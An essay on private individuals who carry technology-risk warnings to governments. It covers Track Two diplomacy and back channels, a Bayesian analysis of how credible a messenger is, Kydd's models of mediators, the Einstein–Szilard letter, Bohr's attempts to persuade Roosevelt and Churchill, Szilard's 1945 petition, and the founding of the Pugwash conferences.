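# Philanthropists and Private Individuals as Informal Diplomats on Technology Risk

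## How a private person can carry a warning to a government

In December 1962, Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who held no public office, spent more than three hours alone with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. He was on an errand for the Vatican and carried a message from President John F. Kennedy about a treaty to ban nuclear tests. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records that Cousins later told Secretary of State Dean Rusk what he had heard in Moscow. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *Looking Back* that Cousins played a critical part in the test ban treaty of the following summer.

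From the first alarms about an atomic bomb in 1939 to the arguments over artificial intelligence in 2026, physicists, editors, industrialists, heads of foundations and founders of companies have carried warnings about dangerous technology to governments, or messages between governments that had little contact. None of them could sign a treaty or order a laboratory to close. Diplomats and scholars have several names for this work and use them loosely enough to cause confusion.

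### Official, unofficial and secret talks

Official diplomacy, or Track One, takes place between people who have authority to speak for their governments. Track Two consists of unofficial talks between private citizens of different countries on matters their governments dispute. William Davidson and the American diplomat Joseph Montville published the idea in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 1981. Their first definition, which Montville quoted 25 years later in *Track Two Diplomacy*, was "unofficial, non-structured interaction", and it rested on the hope that people in conflict will respond to good will and reason. By 1987 Montville had written a more guarded definition, in which Track Two helped official leaders by exploring solutions out of public view and was "in no way a substitute" for Track One.

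Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) points out that Track Two, or unofficial, diplomacy is older than its name. Informal talks between officials are still Track One, or official, diplomacy. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that convenes unofficial talks, describes a 1967 hike near Lake Geneva during which US and Soviet officials made progress towards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

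Track 1.5 dialogues mix private participants with officials who attend in a personal capacity. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), officials take part because they can go beyond their talking points and try out a policy on foreign counterparts before it enters the official process. NTI gives the example of a series on US and Chinese nuclear forces, which ran from 2004 to 2019 and included think-tank experts, retired officials, serving officials and military officers.

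A back channel is a confidential route for messages between governments that bypasses their usual diplomats. Scholars disagree about how broadly to define the term. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, limits it to secret negotiations that the governments have sanctioned. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, includes any secret communication between opposing leaderships that aims at a settlement, whether through their own representatives or through intermediaries, and adds that intermediaries can come from almost any walk of life. Under either definition, a secret meeting of retired generals and professors is a back channel only if the leaders on each side are using it.

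Private talk usually becomes a back channel when a government gives someone a mandate, meaning permission to speak or explore terms on its behalf. The mandate can come after talks have begun. Wanis-St. John notes that some negotiators start as freelancers, without the knowledge of the head of government, and gain official standing once an agreement looks likely. The 1993 Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization roughly followed this pattern. Pruitt counts twelve rounds, and PLO officials attended all of them. Israel relied on two university professors with close contacts in the government for the first five rounds, and government officials led its delegation only from the sixth.

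A private envoy is someone who holds no government office but carries a warning or other message to a government, whether or not anyone asked them to. The term covers both a trusted go-between with a president's approval and a worried chemist who comes uninvited.

### Five different tasks

Carrying a warning to a government can involve at least five different activities, and someone well placed for one of them may be useless at another. Private individuals who do this are commonly praised for "opening a dialogue" or "raising the alarm", phrases that do not distinguish between these activities.

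The most straightforward way is to warn one's own government. This takes expertise, because the official will want to know whether the danger is real, and access to someone who can act. Often no one person has both, so an expert without connections may have to go through a banker or an editor who has no expertise. A citizen who speaks only for himself needs no mandate, and no one needs to be able to deny having sent him.

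Warning a foreign government takes the same things, plus trust that is harder to gain. Its officials have to ask whether the visitor's government is behind the visit and whether the visitor's employer stands to profit. The visitor may also have to worry about the law at home. In the United States, the Logan Act of 1799 forbids unauthorised dealings with foreign governments over their disputes with the country.

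Someone who carries messages between two governments must have access to both and be trusted by both. Accuracy matters more in this role than technical knowledge. Pruitt describes the long secret exchange that preceded the Northern Ireland settlement of 1998. The republican leader Gerry Adams talked to John Hume, who led a rival nationalist party. Hume talked to Irish officials, and they talked to the British. The public knew about some of these conversations, but not that they were being used to pass messages between Adams and the British.

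Governments use private envoys largely because they can disown what the envoys say. Wanis-St. John describes such messengers, including journalists in the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, as doing "officially sanctioned but deniable diplomacy". According to Pruitt, if the story gets out, leaders can say that the reports are wrong, that they concern some other, innocent event, or that the people involved had no authority. That last excuse is most convincing when the messenger really is a private person. But if the sender can easily disown a message, the recipient has a reason to doubt that the sender meant it.

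Private individuals can also float ideas that neither government can risk proposing itself. Track Two talks usually do this, and it requires both expertise and deniability. A government that openly proposes a compromise weakens its position even if the other side refuses. In secret talks, Pruitt observes, either side can withdraw a proposal that attracts no interest. These ideas matter only if they pass from private talks into official policy or negotiation, a step known as transfer. According to USIP, this can happen through confidential briefings, memos, speeches or newspaper articles.

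Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, described an unusually clear case in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, from September 2026. China and the United States had cut off direct military talks in 2022. Beran and her colleagues used private Track Two meetings to float ideas about the level at which the talks might resume and what they might cover, then took the results into formal negotiations. The two presidents agreed to restart the military talks in 2023. In this case a government used private meetings for its own purposes, rather than private citizens changing a government's mind. Scott Kennedy, who runs Track Two talks for a Washington think tank, says in the same report that such talks can gain time and lay groundwork, but need some support from both governments to work.

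The remaining task is to fund other people to do these things. It takes patience as well as money, and the funder may never meet a minister. In 2005 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large grant-making foundation, put Track Two on the cover of its magazine, which Montville took as a sign of the field's standing. Funders have a say in which danger gets a conference, who is invited and whether there is a second meeting. This gives them real influence, though outsiders will find it much harder to trace than a letter to a president.

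### Why an official might believe the messenger

An official who meets with a private envoy usually cannot check the physics or biology behind the warning and has heard alarming predictions before, but still has to judge how far the warning should change their mind.

Bayes' rule gives the answer for anyone willing to put rough numbers on things. It is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it says

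P(serious | warning) = P(warning | serious) × P(serious) ÷ P(warning),

where the bar means "given". The important point is that P(warning), the overall chance of hearing a warning, includes the false alarms. So the official needs to know how often this sort of person would warn if the danger were serious, and also how often the same person would warn if it were not.

If the official initially gives the danger a 20% chance of being serious, then out of 1,000 dangers like it, 200 would be serious and 800 would not. A disinterested expert who warns about 90% of the serious dangers and 20% of the others would give 180 correct warnings and 160 false ones. Since 180 of the 340 warnings would be correct, an official who hears one should raise the estimate from 20% to about 53%.

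Someone who gains from warning, such as a contractor who sells the remedy, might also warn in 90% of the serious cases, but in 80% of the others too. The official would then hear 640 false warnings along with the same 180 correct ones, so a warning would raise the official's estimate only to about 22%. The contractor may know as much as the expert and may be right this time, but the warning is still nearly worthless because the official would probably have heard it whether or not the risk was serious.

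A warning is stronger evidence when the person giving it stands to lose by it, such as a manufacturer who says that the firm's own best-selling product is dangerous. Such people often keep quiet, so suppose they warn in only half of 200 serious cases, but in just 2% of 800 others. They then give 100 correct warnings and 16 false ones, and the estimated chance that a warning is correct rises to about 86%.

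| Messenger | Warns if serious | Warns if not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 90% | 20% | 53% | 3% |
| Gains from warning | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Pays a price for warning | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

The strength of a warning as evidence depends only on the ratio of the two warning rates, which is 4.5 for the expert, 1.125 for the interested party and 25 for the reluctant manufacturer. The last column shows that silence is also informative, but the ranking changes. The expert's silence is far more reassuring than the manufacturer's, because the manufacturer says nothing about half of the serious dangers.

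Warnings add up only if they are independent. It would take thirteen independent warnings from interested parties to move the official as far as one from the disinterested expert, and people who have all signed the same letter after talking to one another are nowhere near independent. A warning can also seem to go against the sender's interests when it doesn't. If the manufacturer expects the warning to bring in regulations that will hurt smaller rivals more, false alarms become more tempting. If their rate is really 20% instead of 2%, the estimate after a warning falls from 86% to about 38%, so an official who misjudges the envoy's motives can be badly wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

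What the official should do also depends on the size of the harm and the cost of the precaution. If the harm would be large enough and the precaution is cheap, either 22% or the original 20% may be ample reason to act.

### When partiality helps and when it hurts

The example takes the warning rates as given, but an envoy decides what to say, and one who badly wants a certain result has a reason to distort the truth. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has built two models of this problem for mediators between adversaries. The models seem at first to support opposite conclusions about whether a mediator should be neutral.

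*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) treats a mediator's advice as "cheap talk", economists' term for messages that the sender gives up nothing to send. One side, the holder, has something that the other side, the challenger, wants. The holder does not know whether the challenger would fight for it. The mediator has some information about this, which may be wrong, and reports to the holder. The holder then makes an offer, and the challenger accepts it or goes to war.

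The more the holder fears a fight, the more it will offer, and a bigger offer makes war less likely. So a mediator who cares only about preventing war should always say that the challenger will fight, whether or not it is true. The holder can work this out and ignores the mediator. A mediator who favours the challenger has even more reason to say the challenger will fight, so the holder ignores that mediator too. But a mediator who favours the holder wants it to give up as little as possible, and would say that the challenger was bluffing if that seemed true. The holder therefore has reason to believe this mediator's warning that the challenger will fight.

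In Kydd's illustrative example, the mediator can be strongly tempted to lie. The holder has 60% of the disputed good and a 40% chance of winning a war over it, and the mediator's information is right three times in five. If the mediator reports that the challenger is unlikely to fight, the holder offers to raise the challenger's share from 40% to 50%. If the mediator reports that the challenger is likely to fight, the offer rises to about 58%. A mediator who privately believes the challenger is unlikely to fight would estimate a 20% chance of war after telling the truth and about 3% after lying. To tell the truth anyway, the mediator must favor the holder considerably. On a scale where 0 means not caring who gets what and 1 means caring as much as the holder does, Kydd's formulas put the honest range at about 0.78 to 1.38. Above that range the mediator is, in Kydd's phrase, "more royalist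 than the king", and will hide a real threat to stop the holder from giving anything away.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two official mediators. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had an emissary tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. This was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where the Russians warned Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Russia was Serbia's friend, and Milosevic gave way. Two cases prove little, and Kydd cites a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the threat of invasion was unimportant. Christopher Gelpi's data on crises between 1918 and 1988 fit the model better, since challengers allied with the mediator gained less from them.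 But many of those mediators were great powers that could threaten or reward their allies, which a private envoy cannot do.

In the model, a government that would bluff to its adversary will also bluff to the go-between, so an envoy who only repeats "they say they will fight" adds nothing to what the government could have said itself. The envoy needs independent knowledge of that government. Kydd thinks good mediators are scarce because the long acquaintance that gives a person such knowledge also tends to make them sympathize with that side. Haig's closeness to the British made him a good judge of their intentions but useless to the Argentines.

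*The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005), a working paper that became a journal article in 2006, examines mistrust between two sides that would both gain from an agreement but each fear that the other will cheat. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each side and no deal is worth 0. A trustworthy side gets at most 1 from cheating, and an untrustworthy side gets more than 1. Each side knows only its own gain from cheating, and even a trustworthy side may stay out if it expects to be cheated. If being cheated is worth −0.2 and the other side has a 50% chance of cooperating, a side does better by cooperating only if its gain from cheating is below 0.8. If that chance rises to 90%, the cut-off rises to about 0.98. A mediator who vouches for each side to the other can therefore bring more of them into an agreement, provided they believe the mediator.

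A mediator who only wants an agreement again fails, because they would vouch for anybody. This time a partial mediator fails too, because a friend of side A would not much mind if A cheated B, and would tell B that A is trustworthy regardless. Both sides can believe only a mediator who would rather see no deal than see either of them cheated. Kydd calls this being "exploitation averse" and traces it to a real preference for a middle settlement, combined with a fear of war that is not strong enough to outweigh everything else.

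The two results conflict less than they seem to. In both models a friend of one side can be honest with that side. This is enough if the doubt is about resolve and only one government has to be persuaded to give ground, so its own friend is the right person to send. If the doubt is about good faith and both governments have to be reassured, the friend must also vouch for one government to the other, which will not believe them. The 2003 model also left out mediators who prefer a compromise to either side's favourite outcome, and Kydd identifies this as the key to the difference. "Neutral" can describe either a person with no view about the terms, who does badly in both models, or a person firmly attached to a fair bargain, who can build trust and, in a similar model by Robert Rauchhaus, can also be believed about resolve.

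Reputation can make up for some bias. Even a moderately partial mediator has a reason to be careful if the parties will never again employ one who vouched for a cheat. Kydd's examples of mediators with this incentive are the merchant judges of medieval trade fairs, who kept records of which traders had broken their word, and possibly the Scandinavian states that specialise in mediation. His counterexample is President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who stood to gain enormously from success and was unlikely to mediate anything so large again. A private envoy who convenes the same scientists every year is in the judges' position, while a famous visitor on a single trip is much closer to Clinton's.

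*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tests a more hopeful theory, in which a mediator can improve the chances of peace despite knowing less than either party and having no power to enforce anything. Kydd objects that the mediator in such models is really an automaton. To keep the parties honest, it must follow fixed rules that sometimes let a conflict happen, even when it has been told enough to prevent one. A person trying to prevent a war would be strongly tempted to break such a rule, and the parties would know it.

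## 1939–1945: physicists warn Roosevelt and Churchill about the atomic bomb

In January 1939 the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard learned that chemists in Germany had split the uranium atom. If each split atom gave off enough neutrons to split others, it would cause a chain reaction, and perhaps make a bomb possible. Szilard had no university post and no friends in government. Since the Munich crisis the previous autumn, he had expected war within a year.

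Szilard first tried to raise money privately and to arrange secrecy among physicists. In his recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, he describes asking wealthy friends to pay for an experiment, but they wanted to know how sure he was that it would work. An inventor of modest means lent him $2,000. With a rented gram of radium, Szilard and a colleague showed on 3 March that uranium gives off about two neutrons for each one it absorbs. Szilard wanted American, British and French physicists to keep such results from the Germans. Enrico Fermi, an Italian Nobel laureate then at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, meaning about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. The plan for secrecy collapsed when a group in Paris published its own findings.

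The Columbia physicists also tried the Navy. Fermi cautiously explained the possibilities to a committee, and afterwards one of its advisers telephoned a colleague to ask who he was and whether he was a Fascist. In July Szilard asked the same adviser for research money and got none.

### Einstein signs and Sachs delivers

That month Szilard calculated that a mixture of uranium and graphite might well sustain a chain reaction. He began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Albert Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, drove out to see him on Long Island. Einstein, who had not thought of a chain reaction, grasped the point quickly and agreed to write to a Belgian minister. Wigner insisted on giving the State Department two weeks to object. Einstein's warning to Roosevelt began as this letter to Belgium.

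Szilard felt uneasy about the plan and consulted an émigré economist, who sent him to Alexander Sachs. Sachs was an economist at the Lehman Corporation, an investment company, who had worked for the New Deal and could get an appointment with President Franklin D. Roosevelt. He advised Szilard to bypass the government departments and promised to give the president a letter from Einstein in person. Szilard drafted a long version and a short one because he did not know how much the president would read. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939.

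Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction seemed almost certain in the immediate future, but a bomb was much less certain. He said a bomb carried into a port by boat might destroy the port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

Ten weeks passed before Sachs saw the president on 11 October. Germany had invaded Poland in the meantime, and Sachs had held back until he thought Roosevelt would pay attention. Szilard and his friends had been about to look for another messenger. By Sachs's account, Roosevelt was unmoved until breakfast the next day, when Sachs told him how Napoleon had sent away the inventor of the steamship. On 19 October Roosevelt wrote to Einstein to thank him and tell him that he had set up a board to investigate (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*).

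### A committee and $6,000

The board, known as the Advisory Committee on Uranium, consisted of Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. Szilard wanted the government's blessing so that he could raise money from foundations, and did not mean to ask the committee for any. But at the first meeting, on 21 October, somebody mentioned costs, and the Army's representative, Colonel Keith Adamson, asked how much the physicists needed. Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with the experiments that would follow. Adamson lectured them that it took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that in the end morale won wars. Wigner answered that, if so, perhaps the Army's budget could be smaller. According to Szilard, Adamson turned around and told them they could have their money.

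The physicists waited months for the money. The government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates the first report of the $6,000 transfer to 20 February 1940. Fermi saw nothing to do until the graphite arrived, so he worked on cosmic rays. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Szilard's private fundraising had hardly gone better, so the delay doesn't show that the letter slowed the work down. The week before the committee met, he had asked a research director at Union Carbide to lend him the graphite, and the director said he wouldn't gamble with the stockholders' money.

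In February 1940 Szilard sent a scientific journal a paper explaining how to make a graphite–uranium chain reaction, and Einstein wrote to Sachs that it would be published unless the government took an interest. This threat worked better than Einstein's prestige alone. Roosevelt called for another meeting, and the committee asked Szilard to hold the paper back. Briggs had at first wanted to exclude Szilard and Fermi from further discussions because the subject was secret, although they had done much of the secret work themselves. Later that year he opened a meeting of a technical subcommittee by telling its members that he would dissolve it when the meeting ended. His reason was that if the government spent half a million dollars and the idea failed, Congress might ask why it had taken advice from people who were not American citizens of long standing.

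### Whether the letter started the Manhattan Project

The Library of Congress, in *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), states that the letter led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) makes the same claim. A series of committees does connect the letter to the project. The U.S. Energy Department's information office, OSTI, more cautiously calls Roosevelt's approval of research in October 1939 the first of many decisions.

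The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that events would have gone very differently without Einstein's letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from someone else. By early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon, and it had failed to persuade the scientists who ran war research to try building one. If nothing had changed after that, Wellerstein thinks, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945.

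The push for a larger American effort came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most easily. Most physicists had assumed it would take tons. Their colleague Mark Oliphant took the calculation to Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist, and an official group called the MAUD Committee spent over a year checking it. In July 1941 the committee reported that about 25 pounds would be enough and that a bomb might be ready in two years. Briggs received the British papers and locked them in a safe. In August Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody was acting on them and to argue the case. Vannevar Bush, who by then directed American war research, took control of the uranium work and briefed Roosevelt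 on 9 October. Federal research agencies spent $468,000 on atomic energy in the year to June 1941 and, not counting Army spending, $13 million between June 1942 and September 1943.

The letter led to a committee that nearly let the idea lapse. The British programme also grew out of a private warning, though, so the committee's record is weak evidence against such warnings in general. Britain barred Frisch and Peierls from secret war work as enemy aliens, and they needed Oliphant's access much as Szilard needed Sachs's. But other experts could check their estimate of the critical mass, which was small enough for an aircraft to carry the bomb.

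Einstein's letter to Roosevelt is famous partly because the American government included it with many early copies of the Smyth Report. Wellerstein points out that Einstein was a well-known pacifist, and that his signature helped to justify the bomb after the fact.

### Bohr and the case for telling Stalin

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked governments for something much harder, that Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, speak privately to Stalin about controlling atomic energy before anyone used the bomb. Bohr had escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the bomb project had advanced. Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who oversaw Britain's share of the work, enlisted him as a scientific consultant. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, described Bohr's thinking in lectures that The New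 York Review of Books later published. Bohr expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to break down and an arms race to follow, and he wanted the approach to Stalin to prevent this.

Bohr's argument depended on timing. While the bomb was unfinished, Britain and America could approach Stalin as allies with a common problem. Once they had it, the same approach would look like a threat, and Bohr thought no great power would give in to one. An early approach would also help the Allies judge one another's sincerity, which they could do only by discussing what each would concede. The danger would be permanent and would outlast any lead in the meantime. In a 1950 open letter to the United Nations, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces, Bohr quoted what he had told the two governments about verification. Every major technical enterprise, including military ones,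 would have to be open to international control. He knew how badly this would suit the Soviet government but hoped that the offer itself might change Soviet policy, which was the weakest step in his argument and can no longer be tested.

Bohr arrived in the United States late in 1943. Anderson approved of his political mission, but Churchill did not know of it. Bohr renewed his acquaintance with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt's, through the British and Danish ambassadors. Frankfurter took Bohr's idea to the president early in 1944 and reported that Roosevelt was interested and wanted Bohr to let London know. If this gave Bohr a mandate, it was a very weak one, because it rested on a secondhand remark that Roosevelt could disown at any time.

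Churchill saw Bohr in May 1944. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had not prepared him for the meeting, and he and Cherwell bickered while Bohr hardly managed to speak. Bohr tried again in a letter on 22 May. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944) compares the physicists to alchemists and their reactions to those inside stars, and gets to Roosevelt's message only in the last sentence. It never mentions the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer knew of no reply, and remarked that it was easy "for even wise men not to know what Bohr was talking about".

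The meeting with Roosevelt in late August went far better, and Bohr left greatly encouraged. About three weeks later Churchill visited Roosevelt at his home at Hyde Park, New York, where they initialled a short record of what they had agreed, the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). They rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the bomb with a view to international control, and agreed that they might use it against Japan. They also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

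Bohr had proposed a private conversation with Stalin, with any public statement to come later, but his idea had changed as it passed through other people. On 22 September Roosevelt summoned Bush and Cherwell to ask whether Bohr was trustworthy and how Frankfurter had learned of the project. Both men vouched for Bohr. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) shows that Bush understood Bohr to favour immediate disclosure, the use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by joint British and American control of the weapon. The last of these is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

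It is unclear whether Roosevelt changed his mind or was merely being agreeable to each visitor. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Hyde Park talks explains that Roosevelt kept no minutes of such conversations. After his death, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, so Churchill had to send them a photograph of his, as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* shows.

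Frankfurter's involvement probably did harm as well as good. He had no official reason to know about the bomb, so raising it with Roosevelt on Bohr's behalf was evidence of a leak. An unofficial approach that would be harmless in most fields looks like a security breach when the subject is secret.

### The Soviet visitor of November 1945

Roosevelt and Churchill had some grounds for suspicion. In the spring of 1944 the Soviet embassy in London had passed Bohr an invitation to Russia from an old friend, the physicist Peter Kapitza, which Bohr politely declined. Other scientists on the project, among them Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, did give secrets to Moscow. Wellerstein (2012) observes in *What Bohr told Beria* that their motive, to share the bomb, was fairly close to Bohr's argument for ending secrecy.

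Soviet intelligence drew the same connection. In November 1945, after Bohr had returned to Copenhagen, it sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky to see him, along with an intelligence colonel and an interpreter. The security chief, Beria (1945), told Stalin in *Beria’s Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* that Bohr's support for the international exchange of science had given them grounds to approach him. Beria described two meetings, on 14 and 16 November, at which Terletsky asked questions that Soviet bomb scientists had prepared.

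Terletsky asked Bohr 22 questions. When asked how many neutrons each split atom releases, which affects how much material a bomb needs, Bohr said more than two but declined to be exact. He claimed not to know what the bombs dropped on Japan were made of, which Wellerstein thinks was a lie. When Terletsky asked about defences against the bomb, Bohr spoke at length about international control. Wellerstein finds almost nothing in Bohr's answers that went beyond the Smyth Report, which was already public. The head of the Soviet bomb programme still wrote a favourable assessment of the answers, possibly to keep Beria happy.

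Roosevelt's government had reason to watch Bohr, since his opinions did attract Soviet intelligence. The interview is evidence against the suspicion that he would give secrets away, though one guarded conversation after the war cannot settle how he would have behaved in 1944. His discretion also had no bearing on whether his advice was sound, but Roosevelt and Churchill treated the two questions as one and so lost the advice. Oppenheimer says that the suspicion ended Bohr's communication with the president, and that Bohr never managed to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War.

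### Franck, Byrnes and the petition

Szilard began urging restraint only late in the war. In January 1944, according to OSTI, he was still pressing Bush to hurry, arguing that the public would not accept the sacrifices peace required unless it had seen the bomb used. By March 1945, with Germany close to defeat, he had written a long memorandum on the need for international control, and Einstein had signed another letter introducing him to Roosevelt. Roosevelt died on 12 April, before they could meet.

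Szilard tried to reach the new president, Harry Truman, but an aide sent him to James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State. Szilard and two other scientists from the project met Byrnes but failed to persuade him. Byrnes opposed talking to the Soviet Union about the bomb at all.

In June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, made the argument in a form officials might find easier to use. The laboratory's head, Arthur Compton, had officially appointed its members, who included Szilard. The Franck Report argued that lasting security would depend on international control, and that the United States would lose goodwill and invite an arms race if it bombed Japan without proper warning. The Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists who advised Truman on atomic policy, preferred an attack to a demonstration.

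The government nevertheless came close to adopting Bohr's proposal that summer. After Roosevelt's death, Bush had given Bohr's memoranda to Stimson, and on 21 June the Interim Committee agreed that the government should discuss the future of atomic energy with its allies at the coming Potsdam conference. At Potsdam, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter, to keep the exchange casual, and mentioned only a powerful new weapon. Stalin wished him luck with it. Oppenheimer criticized Truman's approach as "carrying casualness rather far."

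In July Szilard circulated a petition. He began by arguing that fear of a German atomic attack had justified the work, but that this fear had now passed (Szilard 1945, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*). The final version, signed by seventy scientists on the project, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. None of the signers were at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer advised Edward Teller, who had helped Szilard in 1939, to leave such matters to Washington. The petition went up through the chain of command and did not reach Truman before he used the bomb. Meanwhile, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was looking for evidence against Szilard. On 4 July he sent an enquiry to Lord Cherwell, who had once employed Szilard at Oxford (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Cherwell replied that Szilard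 had been careful about security to the point of brusqueness.

The petitioners did not speak for all their colleagues. In a poll of 150 scientists at Chicago, 83% wanted some kind of demonstration, but they disagreed about where to hold it and what should follow. Another 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would end the war with the fewest Allied casualties.

### Why the appeals for restraint failed

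Szilard and Einstein tried both kinds of appeal, with the same names on the letters, so the results can be usefully compared. The simplest explanation for the different results is that the later appeals asked for much more. In 1939 they asked for attention, and the government could have written off the $6,000 if they were wrong. A 10% chance of an atomic bomb easily justified that risk. In 1944 and 1945 the scientists wanted governments at war to give up some of the advantage of a very expensive weapon and to trust Stalin's response. An official would need to be far more confident before agreeing to that.

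Perhaps the scientists had also strayed outside their field. Their expertise was in physics, and Churchill had some reason to think that he understood Stalin better than they did. But the politicians were divided, which weakens this argument. Late in life, Anderson, who had decades of experience in government, told Oppenheimer that he had never been reconciled to the rejection of Bohr's advice.

Szilard had also lost the leverage he had in 1940, when he could threaten to publish. By 1945 he was working inside a secret military project, and the officials he needed to get around controlled access to the president. This explains why Truman did not see the petition, but not why Byrnes rejected Szilard's case after hearing it in person. Szilard also lost a meeting when Roosevelt died, but that bad luck is only a limited explanation for his failure, because Roosevelt had initialed the Hyde Park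 agreement almost seven months earlier.

The best evidence for why Bohr failed is that insiders with similar views also achieved little. Bush and his deputy, James Conant, wanted international control, and Stimson understood the case for it. All three had rank, clearances and regular access. Yet when Roosevelt talked in September 1944 about a close post-war atomic partnership with Britain, Bush did not mention the damage it might do to relations with Russia, because Cherwell was in the room. The following summer their side persuaded an official committee, but the only result was Truman's remark at Potsdam. This suggests that the request itself was the main obstacle, and that a better-connected or more fluent envoy than Bohr would probably have failed too. The 1939 appeal to build the bomb also nearly failed before the British produced their figures, so the contrast between the two appeals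 is smaller than it looks.

After the war, Szilard tried to reach the Soviet government. He wanted to send Stalin a letter with his proposals but could not get permission under the Logan Act, so he published them as *To Stalin*. He did not speak with a Soviet leader until 1960, when he met Khrushchev. Einstein had signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto against nuclear war in 1955, in the last days of his life.

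## 1955–1972: an industrialist pays for Soviet and Western scientists to meet

The manifesto that Einstein signed in his last days became public on 9 July 1955. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who wrote it, feared that a war fought with the new hydrogen bombs could end the human race. The eleven signatories asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and asked scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and assess the danger. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, attributes the call for a meeting to the signatory Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and communist who headed the World Federation of Scientific Workers.

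The signatories had no money for a conference. Four days after the manifesto appeared, Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist in Cleveland, Ohio, wrote to Russell and offered to pay for one. Eaton's holdings included coal, iron and steel companies and the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway. His one condition was that the scientists meet at his lodge in Pugwash, the fishing village in Nova Scotia where he was born. Russell's circle disliked conditions and turned down both Eaton and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted them to come to Monte Carlo. They planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who did most of the organising, then advised Russell to accept Eaton's offer, in a letter reproduced in McMaster University's *there are many advantages in holding the meeting in Canada*. The organisers insisted that Eaton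 keep their conference separate from the other gatherings he held at the lodge.

### The first meeting

The official list for July 1957 has 22 participants from ten countries. Seven came from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. The organisers left another Australian physicist, Eric Burhop, off the list because his left-wing politics might have put Americans off. Two participants, a Harvard law professor and a psychiatrist who had run the World Health Organization, were not natural scientists.

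Participants met in private and spoke only for themselves. They discussed the hazards of atomic energy, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists. A letter by Eaton's future wife, *Anne Eaton on 1957 conference* (Eaton, 1957), describes the setting, an old Masonic hall. The senior Soviet physicist, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, and Eaton had grey Homburg hats of the same size, and people kept taking the wrong one from the hooks. Skobeltsyn had also gone to the same high school in St Petersburg as the American Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

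The group's closing statement called for an end to the arms race and to bomb tests. Leo Szilard attended but refused to sign it. In a memo that August, Szilard (1957) called the statement "not very exciting" and its passage on tests somewhat misleading, but considered the meeting a very important experiment. He valued the informal talk, in which a man could answer with a frown or a smile without having to say anything.

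In December a small committee met in London and chose three aims for the conferences: to influence governments, give scientists a channel of communication and educate the public. Rabinowitch soon saw that these aims conflicted. He wrote to Rotblat in 1959 that scientists could ignore suspicions about their respectability if they wanted to rouse world opinion, but needed the trust of both establishments to carry ideas between governments. Eaton helped greatly with publicity, but he increasingly made that trust harder to win.

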